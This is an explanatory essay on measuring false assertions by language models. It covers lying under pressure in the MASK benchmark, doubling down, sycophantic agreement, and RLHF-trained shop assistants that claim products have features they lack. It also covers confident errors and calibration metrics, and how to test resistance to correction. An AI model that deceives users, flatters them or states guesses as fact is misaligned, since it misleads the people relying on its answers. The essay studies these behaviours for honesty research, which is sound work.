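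| Agreement with the user | The user mentioned "my £25k allowance" | Ask with no figure, then with a different wrong figure |
| Guess | It has little information about ISAs | Ask in many new conversations: the figure varies |
| Indifference to truth | It says whatever helps to close a sale | Check whether its claims, over many questions, follow its own estimates |

With a plain mistake, unlike most of these cases, the model would give £25,000 without any instruction, story or hint from the user, and would repeat it in new conversations.

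ChatGPT and Copilot took the £25,000 figure for granted when they gave advice, but they may not have asserted anything about the allowance. Asking them directly what the allowance is would show whether they had the wrong figure or had only failed to challenge the user's. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement sycophancy, and it can also affect fact-checking tests. If a tester asks "What is happening in this video of the May 2026 march?", a model that describes the video as the May 2026 march may only be accepting the caption. It is better to ask "When was this filmed?", which doesn't supply a date.

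Guesses are harder to exclude, because a guess stated as fact is still an assertion. Chatbots now answer questions they would once have declined. The Decoder reports on audits of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of prompts the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, and the share they answered falsely rose from 18% to 35%. In 2024 they answered 69% of prompts and were wrong on about 26% of those. If they had answered every prompt at that error rate, 26% of their answers would have been false, so the loss of refusals could account for roughly half of the increase, or more if the declined prompts were harder than the rest. NewsGuard also blames web search, which exposes chatbots to disinformation planted online. A false answer taken from a planted article is not a guess, and the chatbot is likely to repeat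 it in the next conversation.

Within one conversation, a guess can persist as stubbornly as anything else, so only new conversations reveal that it was a guess.

### Asking again without the pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to separate lies from mistakes. MASK stands for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. The paper defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true. It defines belief by behaviour, as the answer the model gives to a factual question when it has no incentive to mislead, provided that answer is consistent with its replies to related questions.

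MASK has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a checkable value, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some other aim, such as drafting a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. The contributors who wrote these prompts had to avoid open instructions to lie, obvious fiction and matters of opinion. They also avoided phrases such as "new evidence suggests", because a model might reasonably change its answer after reading them.

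The procedure has three steps:

- The model answers the pressure prompt, and separately answers a neutral question about the same proposition three times. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, it also answers two indirect questions.
- A second language model reads each response and records which value of the proposition it commits to, if any. Phrases like "some people say" do not count as a commitment.
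- A program compares the values. If the neutral answers conflict, the model has "no belief" on that example and cannot have lied.

Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their labels agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time. After GPT-4o had answered under pressure, they also asked it whether its answer had been truthful. Its replies matched the automatic verdict in 83.6% of the cases that were clearly honest or clearly lies.

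Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Every model was openly honest on fewer than half. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a lie in any run, GPT-4o's rate rose to 63.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's to 42.1%. Models trained with more computing power answered neutral prompts more accurately but tended to lie more, partly because very small models have few consistent beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B lied on only 13.1% of examples but was openly honest on only 13.9%. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots, but the procedure works equally well on newer models.

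For studying persistent false assertion, the most useful part of MASK is the neutral questioning. A model that lies in the usual sense gives the right answer when asked neutrally and the wrong one under pressure, while a model that is sincerely mistaken gives the same wrong answer both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's neutral answers were accurate on 82.2% of examples, so it can have had a consistent false belief on at most the other 17.8%, which also includes refusals and inconsistent answers. Those remaining examples are the ones to start with when testing whether a model will back down if challenged.

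The reference answers would need checking first. Ren and colleagues took them from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a person search the web only when the two models disagreed, so a misconception that both models share would be recorded as fact. This matters a good deal for finding mistakes, but hardly at all for counting lies, which requires comparing *S* with *B*.

One group of MASK prompts, "Doubling Down", tests whether a model will confirm a falsehood it has already told. To a user, this would look exactly like a persistent false assertion. The neutral question distinguishes the two, because a model that is doubling down on a lie answers correctly when asked outside the situation that prompted the lie.

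MASK's weakest point is intent, which Ren and colleagues build into the scenarios but do not check for in the responses. Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. A user who asks for a misleading article knows it is misleading, so the model deceives nobody until the user publishes it. One could call this lying on the user's behalf, but it is also close to ghostwriting or playing a part. GPT-4o's admissions do not settle whether it lied, because an actor would also agree after a play that the lines were untrue. MASK shows convincingly that the models could give a different answer, but it is less clear that every such case should be called a lie.

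### Is all of it bullshit?

Some philosophers would classify language models' false assertions as bullshit rather than as lies or mistakes. Harry Frankfurt gave "bullshit" a technical sense in a 1986 essay, using it for speech whose producer does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter does not. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt adds that bullshit "need not be false" and that what the bullshitter misrepresents is "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

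Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that this describes ChatGPT. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text. In both cases it is indifferent to truth. They call this "soft" bullshit. In "hard" bullshit, the speaker also means to mislead the audience about its aims, and they think ChatGPT may do this too. They reject the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has gone wrong, whereas the model produces true and false sentences in the same way.

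The replies dispute different parts of this claim. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects to applying Frankfurt's category to something that is not an agent. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that a model can bullshit, meaning that it can answer a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. She argues that a model with suitable guardrails need not do so, and that the tendency depends on how each model is made. Routledge, in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, wants to replace a blanket moral judgement with concepts that identify specific kinds of bad output.

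Fisher's reply seems the strongest. A thermometer has no intentions, but its reading still depends on the temperature. The first half of the argument by Hicks and his co-authors therefore shows only that a system without intentions does not intend to convey the truth. It leaves open whether the system's output varies with the facts, and researchers can measure that.

### Measuring indifference

Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, approached the question through statistical analysis of text. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, instead compare what a model claims with how likely it rates the claim. For each statement they record *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. They also put the statement to the model as a multiple-choice question and record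 *p*, the probability that the model assigns to "true". Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here μ₁ is the average of *p* over statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average over statements it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is an ordinary correlation between *p* and *y*.

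Suppose four statements have *p* equal to 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model affirms the first two and denies the others, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it does the reverse, *r* is −0.99 and the index is still 0.01, because a consistent liar also keeps track of the truth. If it affirms the first and last and denies the middle two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop, where an assistant advised a customer on the cheapest of three products. The customer wanted a particular feature. The assistant was told that the product had the feature, that it lacked the feature, or nothing either way. The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people rate highly. Here, the ratings reflected the customer's immediate satisfaction.

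| Llama-3-8b's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues found that the multiple-choice probabilities had changed much less than the claims, so the training had mostly weakened the connection between the two. This fits Fisher's view better than that of Hicks and his co-authors, because indifference came in degrees and the same model had much more of it after one kind of training. The experiment used small models and rewarded them for pleasing shoppers, so it does not show that RLHF in general has this effect.

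The index also cannot classify individual claims, because it describes a set of them. If a model affirms every statement, there are no denials to average and the index is undefined, although an assistant that says yes to everything is a natural example of indifference. And *p* comes from another answer by the same model in a different format, so a gap between *p* and *y* may only mean that the format affects the answer.

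### Can an indifferent model cling to a falsehood?

Saying that a model clings to a claim suggests that it has a stake in the claim. If Hicks and his co-authors are right, it has none, and that part of the description is wrong. The definition of a persistent false assertion can still apply, because it requires only that the model repeat the false statement after an objection.

Indifference to the truth also only partly explains this behaviour. A speaker who doesn't care about the truth and wants to please should drop a claim as soon as the listener objects. ChatGPT's voice mode instead kept its answer of three when Husk disputed its count of the letters in "seventeen". Indifference might explain why the correct spelling had so little effect, but something else must have made the voice mode keep its answer.

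Liang and colleagues distinguish a hallucination that follows the model's own inaccurate estimate from one that disregards its estimate. Both kinds can persist. Suppose two models each repeat a wrong date through five objections. When asked neutrally in new conversations, one gives the same wrong date and assigns it a high probability, while the other gives the right date. The first needs better information, perhaps from a search tool. The second can already give the right answer, so its developers should check how the argument with the user, or the instructions before it, affected the reply.

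## Measuring confidence in a false answer

A confident tone is weak evidence that a model strongly favours its answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each reply was a bare date with no hint of doubt, but the changing answers suggest that the model didn't strongly favour any of them. Researchers can measure confidence in several ways, and whether an error counts as confident can depend on the measure they use.

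### Five measures of one answer

Suppose a user asks for the national animal of Greenland. The correct answer is the polar bear, but the model answers "Arctic fox". The examples below use invented numbers to show how the five common measures work in this case.

Token probability comes from the calculation that produced the answer. Say the model gave "Arctic" a probability of 0.8 and then gave "fox" 0.9. The whole answer has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often average over the *n* tokens instead:

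exp[(1/*n*) Σ log *p*ᵢ] = √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.85.

Some studies use only the probability of the answer's first token (0.8), or that probability minus the runner-up's. If the runner-up were "polar" with a probability of 0.15, the difference would be 0.65.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match the most common one. If the model answers the question ten times and says "Arctic fox" six times, "white fox" twice and "polar bear" twice, agreement is 6/10 = 0.6. But "white fox" is another name for the Arctic fox, so 0.8 would be more accurate.

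Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring how widely the meanings spread:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*),

where *p*(*c*) is the probability of meaning *c*. It is zero if every answer has the same meaning, so a low value indicates high confidence. Eight foxes and two bears give 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, write the formula as −(1/*C*) Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢ), an average over *C* clusters of meaning. Taken literally, this version rates the eight-to-two split as more uncertain (0.92) than the even one. If the average runs over the ten samples instead, it gives 0.50 again, which is probably the intended reading.

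To measure P(True), the researcher shows the model the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. If "True" gets a probability of 0.63 and "False" gets 0.07, then P(True) = 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.07) = 0.9. Stated confidence is the percentage the model gives when asked how sure it is.

| Measure | "Arctic fox" | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.85 | Probabilities of the answer's tokens |
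| Agreement | 0.6, or 0.8 by meaning | Repeated answers |
| Semantic entropy | 0.50 (0 is most confident) | Repeated answers, usually with their probabilities |
| P(True) | 0.9 | Probabilities of "True" and "False" |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | One reply |

Token probability and P(True) require numbers from inside the model. Anyone can obtain these for an open-weight model, whose weights are free to download, but the companies behind the leading commercial models often withhold them (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). Agreement and stated confidence work with any chatbot. So does semantic entropy if the researcher estimates the probabilities by counting answers, as in the example.

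### Errors with above-average confidence

*Delusions of Large Language Models*, by Hongshen Xu and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to use such measures to separate confident errors from the rest. In the paper, an error counts as a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds the model's average confidence in its correct answers on the same dataset. If that average is 0.83 by token probability, then "Arctic fox" is a delusion at 0.85 but an ordinary hallucination at 0.80.

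Xu and colleagues tested open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model gave one main answer per question, always choosing the most probable token, and every measure scored that answer. The table gives the percentage of errors on TriviaQA that counted as delusions. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Stated confidence here is the figure the model gave with its answer.

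| Model | Token probability | Agreement | P(True) | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.5 | 20.1 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.8 | 32.1 | 48.6 | 77.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.7 | 17.1 | 42.5 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.2 | 53.2 | 77.8 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.4 | 41.9 | 71.9 | 29.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, 20.8% of errors are delusions by token probability and 77.8% by stated confidence, so at least 57% of its errors are delusions by one measure and ordinary hallucinations by the other. Stated confidence classifies the most errors as delusions for the three small models, but P(True) does for the two large ones.

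The very high percentages for stated confidence probably arise because models output nearly the same high number for most answers. Suppose a model outputs "95%" for nine correct answers and "50%" for a tenth. The average is 90.5%, so any error with a stated confidence of 95% counts as a delusion, even though 95% is the model's usual figure. Small models behave roughly like this. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion weights mostly output more than 90% confidence whether they are right or wrong, and a measure based on token probabilities separates correct answers from errors much better. A figure like 77.8% may therefore show that the stated number carries little information, rather than that the model is unusually confident in its errors.

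The average confidence of correct answers is a low threshold for what the paper calls "abnormally high" confidence, since many correct answers exceed it. The threshold also varies with the dataset. When confidence is measured by agreement, 41.9% of Qwen2.5-72B's errors on TriviaQA are delusions, compared with 21.7% on Natural Questions. Some of this gap may reflect real differences between the errors. But adding easy questions to a test would probably raise the average confidence of the correct answers, and some delusions would then count as ordinary hallucinations even though the model's answers hadn't changed.

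The share of delusions also depends on the confidence scale. When Xu and colleagues replaced each confidence score with its rank among all the scores on the test, the share of delusions by P(True) for Llama-3.3-70B fell from 77.8% to 31.3%. They also averaged several measures. For Qwen2.5-72B, combining P(True) with agreement reduced the share from 71.9% to 33.5%, which they present as a partial success, but token probability alone gave 23.4%. The model's error rate stayed at 24.7% throughout, so averaging changed only which wrong answers were labeled delusions.

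### Whether confident errors are harder to remove

An arbitrary threshold can still be useful if the errors above it behave differently from those below. Xu and colleagues found several such differences.

The first test used prompts that encouraged the models, more or less strongly, to say "I don't know". With a mild prompt, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 4.3% of the TriviaQA questions that had led to delusions and 18.8% of those that had led to ordinary hallucinations. With the prompt that produced the most refusals, the figures were 40.3% and 69.7%. This is good evidence that the confidence score measures something, because a model that follows such an instruction should decline less often when it is confident. But the second prompt made the model decline 42.3% of all questions, although the model had originally got only 28.8% wrong, so the prompt must have suppressed many correct answers.

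Training the models to refuse gave a similar result. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 training questions from TriviaQA, replaced the models' wrong answers with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the models on mixtures with different shares of these refusals. With 10% refusals, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 21.7% of the questions that had produced delusions and 43.9% of those that had produced ordinary hallucinations. With 50%, it declined 72.7% and 91.3%. The gap nearly closed at 90% refusals (96.2% and 99.1%), but the model then declined 93.4% of all questions.

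The reflection test used a new prompt containing the question and the model's previous answer. The prompt told the model to look for anything misleading or inaccurate, and to reply "I insist" only if it found nothing to improve. All the models insisted on their delusions more often than on their other errors. The test resembles P(True), which also has a model judge its own answer, so some link with confidence is unsurprising. Nobody disagreed with the model or gave it new information, so the test does not measure how it responds to a challenge over several turns.

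The paper's training experiments suggest how a confident error can arise. Xu and colleagues used ALCUNA, a dataset about invented entities, so that the models could not already know the answers. They added wrong answers to the training data in proportions from 0% to 100%, and varied whether all, three-quarters, half or a quarter of the wrong answers to a question were identical. More wrong answers led to lower accuracy and more delusions, and delusions rose faster when the wrong answers matched. When the wrong answers varied, the model still made errors but was less likely to become confident in any one of them. Something similar may happen with a popular misconception, which many web pages repeat in the same form.

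Clean training data also produced a few delusions. The model was confidently wrong on 206 of 30,271 questions with correct answers. These had an average of 27 neighbours each in the training data, similar questions that shared an identical answer, and the model may have confused them. Xu and colleagues then removed training items that closely resembled the 206 questions or shared an answer with them. After retraining, the share of all answers that were delusions fell by 78.7%. This supports the idea that the model confused similar questions, but the removal rule would also remove the 206 questions themselves, so part of the improvement may come from dropping hard questions. Longer training on the full data also reduced delusions.

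Two methods used outside help. The paper calls the first debate, though the models only voted. Three other models answered each question, and the target model's answer was kept only if enough of them gave the same one. Requiring one match cut Llama-3.1-8B's delusions by 41.0% and its ordinary hallucinations by 64.5%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reductions were 29.6% and 72.3%. Requiring all three to match cut Llama's delusions by 83.5%, but the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 69.3% to 31.1% because the vote also rejected correct answers.

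Voting among models is less likely to catch a confident error if the models share it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found hints of shared errors on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPT-4.1 and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option, and both were highly consistent in those cases, but there were too few to rule out chance. On one question, all four models in the study chose D although the official answer is B, which may mean that the official answer is wrong.

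The second method was retrieval, in which the model receives documents relevant to the question. With 20 passages per question, delusions fell by 64.7% and ordinary hallucinations by 67.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, and by 67.8% and 69.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B's delusions fell by more than its ordinary hallucinations (71.8% against 55.1%). Delusions were therefore harder than ordinary hallucinations to remove by prompting the model to question its answer, but about as easy to prevent by supplying relevant documents.

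The model received the documents with the question, before it had answered, so these figures measure how well documents prevent delusions, not how well they correct them. A model that answers correctly when given an encyclopedia passage might still reject the same passage if a user presents it later to correct a mistake. The figures also compare totals with and without documents rather than tracking individual errors, so some of the remaining delusions may be new ones.

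### Certain, although the model knows better

A model that confidently gives a false answer may have learned something false, or it may have the right answer available and give another anyway. Two studies led by Adi Simhi looked for errors of the second kind.

Both studies define knowing by behaviour. The model sees three example questions with answers, then answers a new question six times, once with the most probable tokens and five times with some randomness. It counts as knowing the answer if it is right all six times. The researchers then put the question in a different setting and look for wrong answers. Simhi and colleagues used two settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. The other contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes Alice and Bob, two students who only need to pass a test. The model answers as Bob, the less clever of the two.

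The study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. To separate certain from uncertain answers, it took equal numbers of correct and wrong answers and chose the threshold that minimized the total of wrong answers above it and correct answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were still above the threshold, depending on the model, the setting and the measure.

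If the model is playing Bob, a wrong answer may be part of the role. The second study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), added more realistic prompts, including plain instructions to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B had answered the Greenland question correctly with "polar bear", but after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate" it answered "Arctic fox". The models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they had known. Of the errors under realistic prompts, between 9% and 43% were certain. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that a model might be certain and wrong on roughly three to sixty of every thousand known questions.

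Simhi and colleagues checked their test of knowledge by steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it generates an answer. They computed the average activations for correct answers (*F*) and for wrong answers (*H*), and added a multiple of the difference, α(*F* − *H*), to the activations for a new question. This supplies no facts about the question, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. Steering corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that the test classed as known, and 5% to 7% of those on questions that the model had got wrong six times out of six. This difference supports the test's distinction between the two groups, but steering left most errors on the supposedly known questions uncorrected, so the result doesn't show that the model had the answer to all of them.

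Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on Natural Questions and found that Mistral's high-certainty errors recurred more often than chance would predict. With certainty measured by token probability, 40.6% of these errors appeared under both prompts, compared with 13.6% for random sets of errors of the same size. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain worked well on errors in general but missed many of the high-certainty ones. A probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations, caught more of them.

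In these results, the model by design answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another, and it can be highly confident both times. Such errors are semantic illusions in Kim and colleagues' terms, because a different prompt brings out the right answer. A high confidence score on one prompt is therefore poor evidence that the model will make the same claim when the prompt changes.

### Why training and grading reward confident guesses

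Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation for these errors, with separate arguments for the two main stages of training. The pre-training argument is that some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. If a birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has little chance to learn it, but it learns very well that a date belongs in that place.

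Their proof uses the model as a classifier that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice this classifier's error rate on an even mixture of valid and false statements, minus correction terms that are usually small. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result holds even if every statement in the training data is true.

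Pre-training tends to make a model's probabilities calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely are correct. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. A calibrated model could in principle say "I don't know" whenever its probabilities were low, so there must be a separate explanation for why models guess.

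Kalai and colleagues blame confident false answers on the way researchers grade language models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero, so a model tuned to do well on these tests learns to guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

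They propose to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is three points, and the 10% guess is now worth −2.6. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

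This explains DeepSeek's three birthdays well. The model had no settled answer, and its training had done little to reward admitting that. The explanation is weaker for an error that comes out the same every time, since a pure guess should vary. Kalai and colleagues also mention that models copy errors from their training data, which fits repeated errors better. The ALCUNA experiments also suggest this, because identical wrong answers produced more confident errors than scattered ones. So there may be two kinds of confident falsehood with different remedies. Better grading should reduce guesses stated as fact, but a model that has learned a misconception may be confident enough to meet the confidence target and still be wrong.

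### How well calibrated are newer models?

The models in the experiments by Xu and Simhi date from 2023 and 2024. Most of the evidence on newer models uses stated confidence, because their developers do not release the weights.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model stated a probability *p*ᵢ for each answer, and the main score was the Brier score,

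(1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A wrong answer at 95% adds 0.90 to the sum, while a wrong answer at 30% adds only 0.09. Someone who guesses at random among the four options and always says 25% scores 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103. That was about level with the one human volunteer, who scored 0.105 with a minute per question and internet access. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore also report the average of *p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident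 on all four kinds of question.

The two leaders look much worse on harder material. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, and Scale AI uses the models' stated confidence on it to compute a calibration error, a kind of average gap between confidence and accuracy. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists results from February 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 45.9% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 50%. If it had claimed 100% confidence in every answer, the error would have been 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.4% correctly and had an error of 46%. Some answers marked wrong may be correct, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Even so, a model that is well calibrated on one set of questions can be badly overconfident on another.

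Studies from the autumn of 2026 also had mixed results. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9%, and its accuracy was 97.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence was almost the same, at 97.8%, but its accuracy was only 84.3%. Claude Fable 5 was as accurate as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its stated confidence was only 89.3%. On a harder task, in which models searched financial documents for evidence, Sánchez reports that their stated confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong. That task had only 41 questions, and an audit of the automatic grader found that several of the study's conclusions depended on the grader's scoring.

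In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models judged writers' ages from their style. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. The models that made the worst mistakes reported confidence of 73% to 88%. This is one narrow, unusual task, but it shows that a confidence measure that works on trivia may be useless or misleading on other tasks.

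Confidence can also rank answers usefully even when the percentages are inaccurate. Researchers measure ranking with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its chances of settling open conjectures in geometry. The study included only conjectures where the model put its chances at 50% or more. On the 87 that remained after an audit, its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714.

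Some current tests measure whether models decline to answer, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and gives zero for declining, which matches a confidence target of 50%. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest share of wrong answers among responses that weren't correct, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is close behind at 8%. A model can do well on this measure by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

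### Confident errors that recur

Stated confidence partly reflects style, so measures that use token probabilities and repeated answers are still useful where researchers can get them. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) used both on 22,267 questions and found that post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, makes confident errors much harder to spot. Most errors had low token probabilities before post-training, but thousands had an average probability of 0.95 or more afterwards. Simhi and colleagues saw a similar shift in Mistral, where about 20% of errors scored 0.5 or higher in the base model and about the same share scored 0.9 or higher in the instruction-tuned version.

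Repeated sampling, the obvious way to catch a guess, can't catch an error that the model makes every time. When the tuned models answered the questions behind their confident errors ten more times, they repeated the same invented name or other item for 68.4% of the errors. Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on tuned ones.

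In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) measured how far the internal states of three open-weight models moved in response to small disturbances. If confident errors were fragile, the states should have moved more for those errors than for confident correct answers, but they did not clearly do so. Some confident errors may therefore be as stable inside the model as its correct answers.

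## Measuring resistance to correction

Resistance to correction is how often a model keeps an assertion after someone disputes it, whereas a confidence score describes an answer before any dispute. Objecting to each of a model's false answers and counting how many it keeps can rank models in the wrong order, because the count leaves out how models treat their true answers and how good the objections were.

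### Four kinds of challenge

Suppose a model gives 1648 as the year of the Treaty of the Pyrenees, which France and Spain signed in 1659. The model might then face several kinds of challenge, which deserve different amounts of weight.

| Challenge | Example | How much it should count |
|---|---|---|
| Bare disagreement | The user says the year is wrong | Little, unless the user is likely to know |
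| Argument | The treaty arranged Louis XIV's marriage, and he married in 1660 | As much as its premises and logic deserve |
| Evidence | The user pastes an encyclopedia entry | A good deal, though the user could have altered it |
| Tool result | The model's search tool fetches the same entry | More, because the user had no chance to alter it |

A model's resistance to correction can vary greatly with how the evidence reaches it, and a single figure would average over these differences. For example, Gemini 3 rejected the news articles that Andrej Karpathy pasted in but accepted the news that its search tool found.

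It is often reasonable for a chatbot to stand by its answer when a user disagrees without giving a reason. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and users object to half of its false answers and 5% of its true ones. Out of 2,000 answers, they would object to 50 false ones and 95 true ones, so about two-thirds of the objections would be mistaken. If users objected at the same rates to a less accurate chatbot, it would have more reason to back down.

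### Why the share of kept errors misleads

In a hypothetical test, users dispute the answers of two models without giving a reason. Model A keeps 80% of its false answers and 95% of its true ones, while model B keeps 20% and 30%. If we count only kept errors, A looks much worse, because it keeps false answers at four times B's rate.

Now suppose each model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user disputes every answer.

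| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers kept | 76 of 80 | 24 of 80 |
| False answers kept | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct answers after the objections | 80 | 40 |

Model B corrects 16 errors but abandons 56 right answers. Model A corrects 4 errors and abandons 4 right answers, so its number of right answers stays the same.

The rates differ by 15 percentage points for A and 10 for B, so neither model separates its true answers from its false ones very well. But the objections contained no information about which answers were wrong, so the models could rely on little except their own confidence. A person who was fairly sure of an answer and heard no reason to change it might behave much as A does. A's 80% is therefore not a fault in itself, though it would be if A still kept its errors when it had good evidence against them.

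### Crossing the answer with the challenge

To isolate resistance to correction, an experiment has to vary both whether the model's answer is true and whether the challenge to it is sound. A challenge is sound if it would change the mind of a careful person with the same information. A bare assertion, a fallacy and an irrelevant source are all unsound.

| | Sound challenge | Unsound challenge |
|---|---|---|
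| **False answer** | The model should give it up, and keeping it is the fault to measure | The model has no good reason to change, even though changing might help |
| **True answer** | The model should change or express doubt, because the evidence is misleading | The model should keep it, and dropping it is sycophancy |

A challenge to a true answer can be sound, because even a reliable encyclopedia can contain a misprint, which a researcher can imitate by altering a date. This cell is useful because a model may drop a false answer for reasons unrelated to the evidence. For example, the objection may simply prompt it to answer the question again, correctly this time. If the model also changes a true answer when good evidence points the wrong way, the evidence is probably having an effect.

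Suppose there are two versions of model A, which behave identically under bare disagreement. The table gives invented percentages of answers kept.

| | False answer, unsound challenge | False answer, sound challenge | True answer, unsound challenge | True answer, sound challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 80 | 10 | 95 | 35 |
| Version 2 | 80 | 75 | 95 | 92 |

Good evidence lowers the share of kept errors by 70 points in version 1 and by 5 points in version 2, so only version 2 has the fault. The four rates are more informative than the difference alone, because model B keeps 20% of its errors under bare disagreement and its rate can therefore fall by at most 20 points.

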